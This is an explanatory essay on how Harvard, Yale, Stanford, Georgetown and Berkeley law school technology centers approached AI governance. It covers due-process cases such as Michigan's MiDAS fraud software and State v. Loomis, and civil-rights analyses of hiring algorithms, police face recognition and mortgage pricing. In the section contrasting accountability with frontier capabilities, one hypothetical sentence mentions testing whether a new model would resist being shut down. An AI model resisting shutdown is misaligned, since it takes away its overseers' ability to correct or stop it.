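# How American law school technology centers framed the governance of AI

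## The five law schools and the legal ideas they brought to AI

Technology centers at the Harvard, Yale, Stanford, Georgetown and Berkeley law schools have been among the main places where US lawyers worked out how the law should treat artificial intelligence (AI). The older centers opened around the turn of the century to study the internet, copyright and privacy. Scholars at these schools took up AI later, at first under the heading of "algorithms", the step-by-step rules that computers follow. They applied the law they knew: the constitutional rules of fair procedure, the law of government agencies, civil rights law, and the rules on who pays for harm. They wrote mostly about systems already in use, such as benefits formulas and face recognition searches. They gave far less attention to what the most advanced models might soon be able to do, which other researchers, and in time some legal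 scholars, came to regard as the more urgent problem.

### What the centers do

A law school technology center is a research center, program or clinic at a law school that studies or litigates technology issues. In the Berkeley Center for Law & Technology's *2019-2020 Annual Bulletin*, Jim Dempsey, then its executive director, listed the core functions as teaching, scholarship, convening and student activities. The mix varies by school. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center awards no degrees and offers no courses of its own. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, it takes no institutional position on policy but encourages its members to express their own, so a "Harvard view" of AI is the view of particular people who work there.

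Scholars from different schools settle on common questions at conferences. Berkeley and George Washington University jointly organize the Privacy Law Scholars Conference, where scholars and practitioners criticize each other's drafts. Some events are for officials. In 1998 the Berkeley professor Peter Menell began a course on intellectual property with the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' training body. *Flight Path* (Shaw, 2020), an article in Berkeley Law's magazine, reports that more than 850 federal judges had taken the course by 2020. Harvard's clinic runs a similar forum on privacy, cybersecurity and, more recently, AI for state attorneys general and their staff.

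A clinic is a law school unit in which students, supervised by lawyers, represent real clients. Harvard's Cyberlaw Clinic began in 1999 with a handful of students from one internet law class. According to Harvard Law School's *Cyberlaw Clinic turns 20*, students earn course credit for litigation, contracts and advice, and most clients are individuals, small startups, nonprofits and academics. Students also write to courts and agencies. Two of them helped the mathematician Cathy O'Neil with a comment on algorithmic discrimination for the federal housing department. Clinic students sometimes draft rules, too. Three at Berkeley wrote privacy principles for Oakland, covering issues including license-plate readers and data on students who miss school. The city council passed them unanimously, and neighboring Alameda adopted a similar package.

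Fellowships also do much to spread a center's ideas. In its call for 2008–09 fellows, the Yale Information Society Project offered recent graduates a salary of about $42,250 to pursue their own research and help run the project, and it sought people who wanted careers in teaching or public service. Staff also move into government and advocacy. Alvaro Bedoya, who founded Georgetown's privacy center, became a commissioner of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, according to the Paul & Daisy Soros Fellowships' *About Alvaro Bedoya*. Alexandra Reeve Givens ran Georgetown's technology institute before leading the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group in Washington, according to FOSI's *Alexandra Reeve Givens*.

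### How they began

Berkeley's center came first. Menell had the idea in the early 1990s, when "tech law" meant intellectual property and Berkeley Law did not yet have email. He helped recruit another professor, Robert Merges, and they raised funding with an Oracle executive's help. The Berkeley Center for Law & Technology dates its founding to 1995.

Harvard's center grew out of a 1994 seminar on internet questions. Charles Nesson and Jonathan Zittrain established it in 1996, and the Berkman family gave it $5.4 million a year later. The center took the family's name in 1998, became a university-wide body in 2008, and was renamed the Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society after another gift in 2016. The constitutional scholar Jack Balkin founded Yale's Information Society Project in 1997. In *Free Speech in the Algorithmic Society* (2018), he recalls a time of dial-up modems, before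 Google or Facebook existed.

Lawrence Lessig, who had held the Berkman professorship at Harvard, founded Stanford's Center for Internet and Society in 2000. Stanford CIS's *About Us* calls the center a public interest program and lists free speech, privacy and the public commons among the goods it wants technology to serve. Berkeley's Samuelson Law, Technology & Public Policy Clinic started at about the same time, with a $2 million endowment from the copyright scholar Pamela Samuelson and her husband, Robert Glushko. The Markle Foundation (2000) added $300,000 and expected the clinic to take clients from that fall. The clinic itself seems to count from 2001, since *Looking Back (and Ahead!) at the Samuelson Clinic's 25th Anniversary* (Hall, 2026) gives September 2026 as the date of the anniversary celebration. The foundation expected the clinic's work to include challenging websites that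 track their users and sell the resulting profiles without telling them. Much of the later argument about algorithms concerns the same problem, in which a company holds data about people and makes something from it without their knowledge.

The later centers had narrower aims. CodeX, which Stanford Law School and the university's computer science department started in 2005, uses software to try to make the legal system more efficient. Georgetown's Center on Privacy & Technology was founded in 2014 and works on the intersection of privacy, surveillance and civil rights, according to *Our Work*. Bedoya was particularly concerned that surveillance falls more heavily on people of color and immigrants, according to Silicon Flatirons' *Alvaro Bedoya*. Georgetown's Institute for Technology Law & Policy followed in 2016. By the institute's tenth anniversary, the law school was teaching more than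 70 technology courses, 17 of them on AI, according to the Georgetown Law Tech Institute (2026).

Stanford's Regulation, Evaluation, and Governance Lab (RegLab) differs from the other centers. Its engineers and lawyers work alongside government agencies and build AI tools for them, according to Stanford RegLab's *About*. The law professor Daniel Ho is its founding director, and Justia's *Daniel E. Ho* lists him in that post from 2018. So the centers never shared a single attitude to AI. A clinic may help a client fight an automated system while a lab at the same school or another one helps an agency build a better system.

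### From copyright to algorithms

Catherine Crump, the director of the Samuelson Clinic, told Shaw in 2020 that copyright had dominated the 1990s and that government surveillance became the main concern after the attacks of September 11, 2001. By 2020, she said, her students were asking what police did with footage from doorbell cameras. Harvard's clinic made a similar shift, from the "copyright wars" of the late 1990s to privacy and speech. In 2017 it took on a program on algorithms and justice as part of a new, separately funded initiative on AI ethics.

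Yale's fellowship call for 2008–09 listed telecommunications, intellectual property, privacy and even bioethics among its subjects, but not AI. The Yale Information Society Project's *The Information Society Project Fellow* (2025), the call for 2026–27, listed AI first, ahead of the "digital public sphere".

The path had a technical reason as well as an institutional one. Digital communication works by making and moving copies of data, so nearly everything people do online leaves a record. Once storage and computing became cheap, companies and governments could pool those records and use them to sort people and predict what they would do. Balkin calls the result the Algorithmic Society, in which algorithms and AI agents make many social and economic decisions. This was familiar to privacy scholars because the same companies held data from the same people, although they were now using it in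 new ways.

Older subjects such as intellectual property and privacy shaped the centers' work on AI. Berkeley's AI events in 2018 and 2019 included a day on "IP and Privacy" and a seminar for executives on averting IP and privacy litigation, as well as a broader symposium on how to govern machines in the public interest. The scholars also kept their ways of working, which Julie Cohen of Georgetown criticizes in *From Lex Informatica to the Control Revolution* (2021). She writes that judges and legislators move slowly and look backward, searching for analogies and reusing familiar concepts. Scholars pick up the same habit, which at its worst becomes a denial that anything fundamental has changed. Her main example is free speech law, where lawyers have likened social media platforms to company towns and to common carriers such as telephone companies, although neither ever chose what to recommend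 to each listener.

Early writing on AI law relied on this kind of analogy. Margot Kaminski, a law professor at Colorado who is also affiliated with Yale's project, recalls in *The Developing Law of AI* (2023) that the first debates were about what should happen when a machine replaces a driver, a doctor or a judge. Analogy gives courts a starting point, because they already know what a careful driver owes to other people on the road. It is less useful when a machine can do something no person has been able to do before.

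Balkin argues that debates about whether robots will escape human control distract from the people and companies who use robots to exercise power over others. Many of the scholars were already interested in civil rights when they began studying technology. Sonia Katyal of Berkeley had planned to become a civil rights lawyer, and told Shaw that she found equal protection, privacy and due process becoming questions about technology.

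Cohen traces technology law to two founding texts of the late 1990s, Lessig's book *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* and Joel Reidenberg's article "Lex Informatica". Reidenberg wanted public authorities to step in while engineers were still developing networks and technical standards. Legal scholars had a model for early intervention from the start, so their later preference for systems already in use needs further explanation.

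### Four bodies of law

Procedural due process is the US constitutional rule that government must give notice and a fair hearing before taking away liberty or property. Suppose a state agency uses a formula to set a disabled man's hours of home care, and the formula cuts them in half. His lawyer will want to know whether the agency told him why, and whether he can put his case to someone who can restore the hours. The rule binds government, so it does not ordinarily apply to a private bank that turns down a loan.

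Administrative law governs how agencies use the powers that legislatures give them. Agencies must stay within those powers, must often publish proposed rules for public comment, and must be ready to defend their reasons in court. If a tax agency buys software to choose which returns to audit, an administrative lawyer may ask whether the agency has in effect made a new rule without consulting the public. Unlike the complaint of the man with the home care formula, which is about his own case, this one is about how the agency set its policy for everybody. The Georgetown Law Tech Institute's *Initiatives* describes the institute's project on redesigning administrative government for the information economy.

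Civil rights law forbids discrimination on grounds such as race, sex or disability in areas including work, housing and lending. A landlord who rejects every applicant below a certain computer-generated score may turn away Black applicants far more often than white ones without ever learning anyone's race. Under the theory of disparate impact, a neutral practice like this can be unlawful because it burdens a protected group more than others.

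Liability is the duty to pay for harm. When a car driving itself hits a cyclist, the cyclist can sue the person behind the wheel, the carmaker or the company that wrote the software, and a court decides which of them, if any, must pay. This duty normally arises after somebody has been hurt, though the prospect of paying may make companies more careful beforehand.

### Who answers for a system, and what a model can do

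Each of these examples involves a deployed AI system, meaning one already in use on people. Each also leads to an accountability framing, which focuses on which person or body must explain, justify or pay for what the system did. Frontier capabilities, a different object of study, are what the most advanced AI models can do, or may soon be able to do, whether or not a company has released them.

The same company can face both kinds of question in one week. Suppose a county uses its chatbot to answer questions about food assistance, and the chatbot gives a family the wrong deadline. The family has lost money, the county chose the product, and a contract divides the responsibility, so a lawyer can start working on the case. Meanwhile, the company is testing the chatbot's successor to learn whether it could help an amateur make a dangerous virus, or whether it would resist being shut down. No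 county has bought the new model, so no family has lost anything because of it. The evidence is in the company's internal technical tests, and there may be nobody yet with a reason to sue.

A lawyer can favor regulating AI before it causes harm without having a view on frontier capabilities. Kaminski contrasts liability, which compensates individuals after harm, with risk regulation, which tries to reduce harm across a whole population in advance, usually through an expert agency. By 2023, she found, regulators in Europe, Singapore and the United States had turned to risk regulation for AI. Yet the harms they had in view were mostly those of everyday systems: opaque decisions, poor data and discrimination. For example, a rule that makes an employer check a hiring tool for bias before using it acts in advance, but it regulates an everyday system.

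In 2023 and 2024, the events in the Berkman Klein Center's *Ethics and Governance of AI* listing covered topics such as face recognition, the monitoring of workers, content moderation and copyright. Later talks addressed broader dangers. The center hosted one in May 2025 on the national security problems of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most mental work, and another in February 2026 on using liability law against catastrophic AI risk. Talks are easy to arrange, so they are weaker evidence of how a center's researchers spend their time than a record like that of Stanford RegLab. Members of RegLab's team contributed to a June 2025 report on frontier models for California, but most of the 2026 entries in its *News* are about public services, the courts and outdated laws.

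## The view that automated decisions require notice, reasons and review

The due process view of AI took shape in 2008, when the Maryland law professor Danielle Citron argued in *Technological Due Process* that government software was undermining the procedural protections of US administrative law. Agencies owed people notice and a hearing when they decided individual cases, and usually a chance to comment when they made general policy. Software decides cases and makes policy at the same time, and Citron found agencies using it with neither safeguard. She had presented a draft at Harvard, where a post on the Berkman Klein Center's website described the article as the start of a new field of legal study.

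Her main example is Colorado. In September 2004 the state began using a system to decide who qualified for food stamps, welfare and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes. By April 2007, programmers translating the eligibility rules into code had introduced more than 900 incorrect rules. One denied Medicaid to patients with breast or cervical cancer because of income limits that no federal or state law authorized, and the state took about two years to fix it. Another gave food stamps to college students who worked too few hours to qualify. The error rate for food stamps rose from about 2.9% before the launch to 7.4% in 2005, when the national rate was 5.5%. Caseworkers had to enter fictitious data to get around the system's mistakes, and officials published nearly 6,000 pages of workarounds.

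The benefits software prompted caseworkers to say whether an applicant was a "beggar", a question that no federal or state policy called for. If a woman lost her food stamps because of the answer, the caseworker may have got the facts wrong, which a hearing could correct. Or the programmers may have invented a rule, in which case the public should have had a chance to object. The system kept no record of the steps behind each decision, so neither the woman nor a judge could easily find out which had happened.

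Citron wanted systems to record the facts and rules used in each decision, so that a notice could tell people how their case had been decided. She also wanted agencies to warn hearing officers that computers make mistakes, and hearing officers to explain how much they had relied on a computer's decision. She proposed that vendors publish their source code and that agencies run test cases, written by independent policy experts, before launching a system and again whenever the policy changed.

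### Mathews v. Eldridge and Michigan's fraud software

Courts decide how much process the government owes someone by using a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 Supreme Court case about a man whose disability benefits the government had stopped. A court weighs three factors. The first is the importance of what the person stands to lose. The second is the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure, and how much a better procedure would reduce it. The third is the government's interest, including the cost of doing more. George Eldridge lost because the justices thought written submissions, with a full hearing later, gave him enough protection.

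In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which looked for fraud in claims for unemployment benefits. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described how the system took a worker's income for a three-month quarter and spread it evenly over the weeks. If a woman earned $6,500 in the first half of a 13-week quarter, lost her job, and truthfully reported no income after that, the system would attribute $500 of income to every week, including those when she claimed benefits.

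The system then sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire and gave her ten days to reply. Certain answers, or no reply, automatically led to a finding of fraud, according to the 2023 appeals court opinion in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (FindLaw). Claimants alleged that the questionnaires went to online accounts many of them no longer used, and that the agency did not follow up by email, mail or phone (*Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc*, 2019, Justia).

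In late 2016 the state re-examined 22,427 of the 53,633 cases the system had flagged and found no fraud in 20,965 of them, a 93% error rate, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). A fuller official review followed, covering 62,784 fraud findings that people had not appealed. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports that the agency reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings the computer had made alone and 44% of the 22,589 that had also gone to an investigator. In total, it reversed about 44,000 findings, or 70%. Some people had more than one case, so this fits the estimate of about 40,000 people wrongly accused in Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (2024).

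In most of the reversed cases, the claimant had received too much money but had not meant to cheat. The software often identified overpayments correctly, but it had no good way to tell a confused claimant from a dishonest one. A conversation with the claimant or the employer might have settled the question.

Under the first *Mathews* factor, people had a great deal to lose. In December 2014 the agency told Grant Bauserman, who had collected benefits the previous winter, that he owed $19,910. He appealed in time, but the agency took his tax refund in June 2015. That September it declared its findings void, and it later returned the money. According to Carr, others lost their homes or went bankrupt.

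The risk of a mistake was very high, and a fairly simple safeguard was available. In August 2015 the agency switched to having trained staff decide every fraud case and contact the claimant or employer when they needed more information, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016).

The state had reasons to automate. It owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, and its auditor had found that the agency might be failing to detect millions of dollars in overpayments. But MiDAS cost about $47 million, and the 2017 review alone led to more than $20.8 million in refunds. The fund that received penalties and interest from people accused of fraud grew from about $3 million in 2011 to $155 million in 2016. A court should give no weight to income from false accusations, and without that income the state's case for skipping human review looks weak.

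Years before MiDAS existed, Citron had pointed out that the *Mathews* test is flawed because courts apply it to one case at a time. Suppose an expert would charge $50,000 to find a fault in the code, and the claimant stands to lose $5,000. In that case alone, the extra process is not worth its cost. But if the same fault would cost 10,000 people $5,000 each, finding it saves them $50 million, and the programmers have to fix it only once. A court should therefore compare the expert's fee with the total loss to everyone the fault would hurt, not with one claimant's loss.

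### What the Michigan lawsuits won

The lawsuits produced limited gains. One federal suit ended in a 2017 agreement that committed the agency to the changes it had made since August 2015, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017). In another, *Cahoo*, a federal appeals court held in 2019 that people clearly had a right to a hearing before the state took their property, even if a computer had made the decision.

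By 2023 that case had only four plaintiffs, because the trial judge had refused to let them sue on behalf of everyone affected. All four had stopped receiving benefits before the accusations, and the state had sent them notices, with a right of appeal, months or years before it took any money. The appeals court ruled that the two remaining agency supervisors were immune from damages because no earlier case had clearly established that such notices were inadequate. It did not decide whether the notices were constitutional.

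In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), four of the Michigan Supreme Court's seven justices held that people can sue the state for money when it violates their due process rights under the Michigan constitution. Two of the three dissenters thought only the legislature could create such a remedy. The third would have kept an older test, which sometimes allowed courts to award damages, and would have denied them in this case. The ruling let Bauserman's claim proceed without deciding whether MiDAS had violated anyone's rights.

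The parties then settled for $20 million. The State of Michigan (2022) explained when it announced the settlement that an earlier ruling had limited the case to people from whom the state first took money on or after March 9, 2015. Carr counts about 3,000 plaintiffs, and another account gives the number of people paid as more than 8,000. On either count, the settlement left out most of the people the system had wrongly accused, although many had received refunds earlier.

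### When the law should demand an explanation

A hearing is of little use to someone who cannot learn the reasons for a decision. Eric Loomis raised this problem in *State v. Loomis*. A Wisconsin judge had sentenced him to six years in prison after seeing a score from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates a defendant's risk of committing another crime. The company kept its formula secret, and Loomis argued that he could not challenge the score without knowing how the program calculated it.

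The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him in 2016. The justices reasoned that he could check the information that went into the score, and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. But they said a score must not be the deciding factor, and they required sentencing reports to warn judges that the formula was secret and that some studies had found racial disparity in risk scores. The warning resembles the one Citron proposed for hearing officers, but it is a weak remedy because a judge who reads it still cannot check the score.

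In *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017), Finale Doshi-Velez, Mason Kortz and colleagues in a working group at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that automated decisions could be explained without revealing any code, which would avoid the secrecy problem. The group said an explanation should tell people which factors mattered most, whether changing one of them would have changed the result, and why two similar cases came out differently. Engineers can often find this out by changing one input and watching the output. Bauserman, for example, could have learned which week's earnings had caused the accusation.

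The Harvard group thought that only some decisions need an explanation, and noted that the law treats human decisions the same way. The law typically demands an explanation when a decision affects somebody else, finding a mistake would make some remedy possible, and there is reason to suspect one. The group recommended holding AI to a similar standard for the time being. Lawyers were then debating whether the European Union's new data protection law had created a general right to an explanation. The group's standard is narrower than such a right and probably easier to apply. It is harder to meet with large language models, since the reasons a model writes out may not match the computation that produced its answer, but varying the inputs can still reveal a good deal.

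### Buying software as a form of policymaking

Deirdre Mulligan and Kenneth Bamberger of Berkeley looked at an earlier stage, when an agency acquires a system. In *Procurement as Policy* (2019), they argued that agencies buy machine learning systems much as they buy other goods. These systems find patterns in data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote, but their designers still make policy choices when they decide what the system will predict, which data it will use, and how many false alarms are acceptable. If officials leave these choices to a vendor, nobody with public authority has thought them through, and the public has had no chance to comment. Mulligan and Bamberger wanted agencies to apply their own expertise to these choices, explain them, and use systems whose assumptions officials could see and question.

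The record in Michigan supports them. The trial judge in *Cahoo* found that the state had relied heavily on its contractors, who designed the system, monitored its performance and trained state employees. Whoever decided to treat an unanswered questionnaire as fraud in effect wrote a rule about the burden of proof.

*Government by Algorithm* (Engstrom, Ho and colleagues, 2020) provided the best early evidence on how often agencies buy their AI. The Stanford-led team surveyed federal agencies for the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure. David Engstrom told Federal News Network that much of the earlier debate had been about criminal justice. His co-authors included Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who later worked on frontier AI policy.

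For *AI's Promise and Peril for the U.S. Government*, Engstrom, Ho and colleagues (2020), a team that included lawyers and computer scientists, looked for uses of AI at 142 of the most significant federal agencies. They found that 45% had at least experimented with machine learning or related tools, for tasks that included detecting insider trading and health care fraud. Government employees had built more than half of the tools, and the team thought that many of the most compelling ones came from inside agencies. The argument about procurement therefore covers only part of federal AI, though in-house programmers can also make policy without realizing it, as some did in Colorado.

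The team recommended that agencies hire more technical staff, partly because people who cannot build a system will struggle to judge one. It also suggested setting aside a random sample of cases for officials to decide without the software, so that the agency would know to investigate if those decisions began to diverge from the ones made with it. Later that year ACUS's *Statement #20 Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) listed issues for agencies to consider when they adopt AI, but it did not bind them.

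Outsiders have found it difficult to do similar research on the states. Yale's Media Freedom and Information Access Clinic sent public-records requests to three Connecticut agencies about algorithms used in child protection, school assignment and hiring, and received incomplete answers. In its 2022 report, *Algorithmic Accountability*, the clinic concluded that the public could not use records law alone to find out whether such systems were accurate or fair. An ordinary claimant with an appeal deadline would probably learn less than the clinic's students, who had legal training and plenty of time.

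### Objections and replies

Because the constitutional rule binds only government, a private lender could use software as bad as MiDAS without violating it. *The Scored Society* (Citron and Pasquale 2014) proposed similar protections for people whom private companies score, for instance as credit risks. Legislators can write such protections into statutes, and federal law already requires lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse credit. But this approach needs a new law for each field, and it does little about unreleased models because there is no decision yet to explain.

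A more damaging objection is that individual hearings can miss errors that affect a whole system. Records from Michigan pointed to a major fault in importing data, so MiDAS often accused people without all the information it needed, according to Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*. A claimant could win an appeal while the fault remained for everyone else. Ho, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation as Due Process*, complain that the federal case came to depend on the wording of notices, and that the judges never considered how the state could have designed a better system.

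They reply that due process itself requires testing. Under the *Mathews* test, a court must weigh the risk of a mistake, and an agency that has never measured its error rate cannot say what that risk is. Ho and colleagues found chatbots on state websites in 25 states and little rigorous evaluation of any of them. California stopped payment on 1.1 million unemployment claims that a vendor's software had marked as suspicious, and more than half turned out to be legitimate.

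They also use the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) to show that testing is feasible. Federal auditors began checking its telephone help line in the 1970s and found that about 87% of answers were correct. The IRS started its own program of test calls in 1988, and in 2023 it reported 90.4% accuracy on tax law questions. The questions have changed since the first audit, so the two figures can't be compared reliably to measure progress, but the IRS's experience shows that an agency can monitor a large public service for decades.

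Testing would also help with failures that don't involve AI. In Missouri, people seeking food stamps waited for hours on the phone for a required interview, and the state then denied their applications because they had not completed one. A federal judge ordered monitoring of the state's performance. Human staff had produced much the same kind of arbitrary denial as Michigan's software, so replacing a computer with an understaffed office does not by itself give people due process.

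Another weakness of human review is that people often defer to machines. Citron cited research on this "automation bias", including studies in which people followed a computer's advice even when they suspected a malfunction. Caseworkers in Colorado, California and Texas had reviewed their systems' decisions, but the errors still got through. The Michigan figures are consistent with this, since the agency reversed 44% of the fraud findings even when investigators were involved. But investigators may have received harder cases, and judges at the agency's hearings changed or reversed 41% of all its decisions in an ordinary year. So we cannot tell from the figures how much of the problem was due to deference.

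Warnings and written reasons may make reviewers more careful, but testing the staff and the software together is a better response. In 1989 the IRS tried a program that guided employees through the questions they should ask taxpayers. Accuracy seemed to rise by 21%, but auditors pointed out that the IRS had not checked whether employees used the program properly, or at all. The White House budget office then refused further money until the IRS had done more testing. Requiring such tests is stricter than requiring a "human in the loop", and the evidence from Michigan suggests that agencies need the stricter standard.

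Notice and hearings remain necessary. Appeals resolved 4,955 of Michigan's fraud cases, and complaints from claimants helped expose the system. On this evidence, though, an agency that offers hearings must also measure its errors to fulfill its duty.

### The rules in 2026

Federal policy has moved partway toward this position. In April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies to apply minimum safeguards to "high-impact" AI, which includes systems whose output is a main basis for decisions with legal or other significant effects on people. Agencies must test these systems before use, assess their likely impact, monitor them, train the staff who run them, and give people access to human review and an appeal where appropriate. Agencies had until April 2026 to comply or stop using the systems, although an agency's chief AI officer can grant waivers.

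The memorandum is weaker on notice. The 2024 version it replaced also told agencies to notify people when AI led to a decision against them. A right of appeal is less useful to someone who does not know that software was involved. The memorandum is also easier for a later administration to withdraw than a statute would be, because it is a White House instruction to its own agencies.

In 2023 Connecticut passed a law requiring the state to publish an inventory of its AI systems and to assess the impact of new ones before using them. The law covers some of the information the Yale clinic had struggled to find. Since January 2026, Texas has required state agencies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, which is a much smaller duty than giving reasons for a decision.

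Ho and colleagues found that states are unsure how much they may automate benefits decisions, because federal rules require civil servants to decide eligibility while other rules push states to buy technology from outside. Some states have gone ahead with automation under little federal supervision. The White House memorandum does not provide that supervision, because it covers federal agencies, and states run the unemployment and food stamp systems in which many of the worst failures have occurred.

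## The view that AI is a civil rights problem

Unlike due process, civil rights statutes bind private companies, and they can address harms that notice and hearings would not cure. For example, a company could truthfully explain every rejection even though its software rejected Black applicants twice as often as white ones. Many legal scholars saw this kind of discrimination as the main danger of AI. *The Racist Algorithm*, a review essay in the *Michigan Law Review*, discusses the work of Frank Pasquale, a law professor affiliated with Yale's Information Society Project. Pasquale was concerned about automated decisions on matters such as credit and jobs, rather than machines trying to wipe out humanity.

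### How data produce bias

The standard account is *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2016), which appeared in Berkeley's *California Law Review*. *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (Barocas and Selbst, 2015) summarized the argument in July 2015 for the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces laws against job discrimination. Barocas and Selbst were mostly interested in unintentional bias. An employer could use software to hide deliberate discrimination, but they expected unintentional discrimination to be far more common and easier to overlook.

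Before software can pick good call center workers for a company, someone must decide what "good" means. It could mean people who stay for a year or people who sell the most, and each choice may favor different groups. The software then learns from the records of the company's past employees. If supervisors gave disabled workers low marks for equally good work, the software will treat those marks as accurate. If the company has employed few older people, the software will have few examples from which to learn what a successful older worker looks like.

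Employers also rely on facts that are cheap to collect, such as the reputation of an applicant's university. Many give it great weight, though it may reveal little about job skills. Members of some groups are less likely to have attended a famous university, so the software will overlook more good candidates from those groups.

Even accurate software can discriminate through a proxy, a fact that stands in for a protected trait such as race. Evolv, a company that predicted how long employees would stay, found that the distance between home and work was one of the best predictors. Because of residential segregation, that distance can also reveal much about race. Evolv stopped using it, but some other companies did not. Barocas and Selbst saw no obvious way to decide how closely a useful fact must track race before an employer should give it up.

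### A hiring claim in numbers

Suppose 500 white people and 200 Black people apply to the call center. The software passes 200 of the white applicants (40%) and 48 of the Black applicants (24%) to a recruiter. Under the four-fifths rule, a federal guideline from 1978, a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate is evidence of disparate impact. Here the Black applicants' rate is 60% of the white applicants' rate. The software would have had to pass at least 64 Black applicants to meet the guideline.

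The rule is only a rough guide, and courts also ask whether chance could explain the gap. In this case it almost certainly could not. If only five Black people had applied and one had got through, the ratio would be even lower, at 50%, but it would prove very little.

A disparate impact claim under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 has three steps:

1. The applicants show that a particular practice burdens their group more than others. The figures above should be enough.
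2. The employer shows that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. It might produce a study showing that people with high scores are more likely to stay for a year.
3. The applicants can still win by showing that a less discriminatory practice would serve the employer's purpose and that the employer refuses to use it. Suppose the software works about as well without commuting distance, and then passes 66 Black applicants (33%) and 200 white ones. The ratio rises to 82.5%, and an employer that insists on the old version should lose.

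Barocas and Selbst thought that many real claims would fail. When a proxy makes the software more accurate, the employer has a good defense at the second step, because the score predicts something that matters for the job. When biased records make the software less accurate, the usual tests overstate its accuracy because they compare its predictions with those same records. The third step is also difficult, because an employer that buys a finished product often cannot change it, and a court may hesitate to say that the employer "refused" to.

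Courts could insist that every test measure a minimum requirement of the job, but Barocas and Selbst believed this would all but end data-driven hiring. They did not want that, partly because human hiring is biased too. They also noted that employers can change the job as well as how they select people for it, since different people would succeed with better training or a more family-friendly workplace.

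Swisher, in *Classifying and Countering AI Proxy Discrimination*, also sees a problem at the first step, where plaintiffs normally have to identify the practice that causes the gap. A model may combine a hundred facts, none of which causes the gap alone. Title VII should help, because it lets plaintiffs treat a process as a single practice if they can show that its parts cannot be separated. Swisher would go further by measuring how much a person's score reveals about their race and presuming discrimination above a set level. Lawmakers would still have to choose that level, which is much the same judgment that Barocas and Selbst found hard.

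### Police face recognition

Georgetown's Center on Privacy and Technology describes its work as exposing the "disparate impact of surveillance". The term comes from employment law, but Title VII does not cover policing, and the Supreme Court held in 1976 that a claim under the Constitution's equal protection clause requires proof of a discriminatory purpose. Software that accidentally works badly on Black faces would not meet that test. The Center has mostly taken its evidence to legislators and the public.

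*The Perpetual Line-Up* (Garvie, Bedoya and Frankle, 2016) drew on records requests that the center sent to more than 100 law enforcement agencies. Ninety gave substantive replies, and at least 52 had used or acquired face recognition. Garvie and colleagues estimated that police networks held photos of 48% of American adults, or more than 117 million people. Many of them had never been arrested, because at least 26 states let police search driver's license photos or request such searches. In Pinellas County, Florida, officers ran about 8,000 searches a month on the sheriff's system and did not need a reasonable suspicion of anyone to do so. Only four of the 52 agencies had a public policy on using the technology.

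The evidence on race came mainly from a 2012 study, co-written by an FBI expert, that tested three commercial algorithms on mug shots from Pinellas County. All three were 5% to 10% less accurate on Black people than on white people. One failed to find the right person 11% of the time for white subjects and 19% for Black subjects. Such a failure can harm an innocent person, because many systems return the most similar photos they have even when none is a good match. Black people were also more likely to be in the mug shot databases. In Minnesota, they made up 5.4% of the population in 2014 but 24.5% of those arrested.

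One study of three algorithms was limited evidence about a whole industry, and Garvie and colleagues acknowledged that research was scarce. Two major vendors told them they did not explicitly test for racial bias. Better evidence came in 2019, when the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, found that many algorithms produced far more false matches for Black and Asian faces than for white ones, though the gaps were much smaller in some of the most accurate algorithms. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, after a false match linked him to a theft he had not committed.

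Garvie and colleagues proposed restrictions rather than a ban. Their model law would require reasonable suspicion for searches of mug shots and, in most cases, a court order based on probable cause for searches of license photos. It would limit live scanning of crowds to life-threatening emergencies. The Center on Privacy and Technology's *The Perpetual Line-Up* (2018), a web page about the report's effects, lists a Maryland bill based on the model, the end of Vermont's searches of license photos, regular NIST tests for bias, and a congressional hearing. San Francisco banned the technology for its police and other city departments in 2019, Maine restricted it in 2021, and Maryland finally passed limits in 2024. Many groups campaigned for these laws, so the center deserves only part of the credit.

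### Mortgage prices

Researchers rarely see the data that lenders use, which makes discrimination in lending hard to measure. Robert Bartlett, then a law professor at Berkeley, and three colleagues from its business school addressed this problem in *Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2022). The law lets lenders charge minority borrowers more on average only if the difference reflects creditworthiness. The team therefore looked for loans on which lenders do not bear the risk of default.

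Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-backed companies, guarantee many US mortgages. They charge lenders a fee set by a grid, based mainly on the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the home's value. Credit risk costs the lender the same amount for any two borrowers in the same box on the grid. If one of them is Black and pays a higher interest rate than the other, creditworthiness is not a good explanation.

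Black and Latino borrowers paid significantly more on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac loans and on loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA). Bartlett and colleagues estimated the extra cost at more than $450 million a year. Online "fintech" lenders, which rely heavily on algorithms, had gaps similar to those at other lenders on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac loans, and smaller gaps on some FHA loans.

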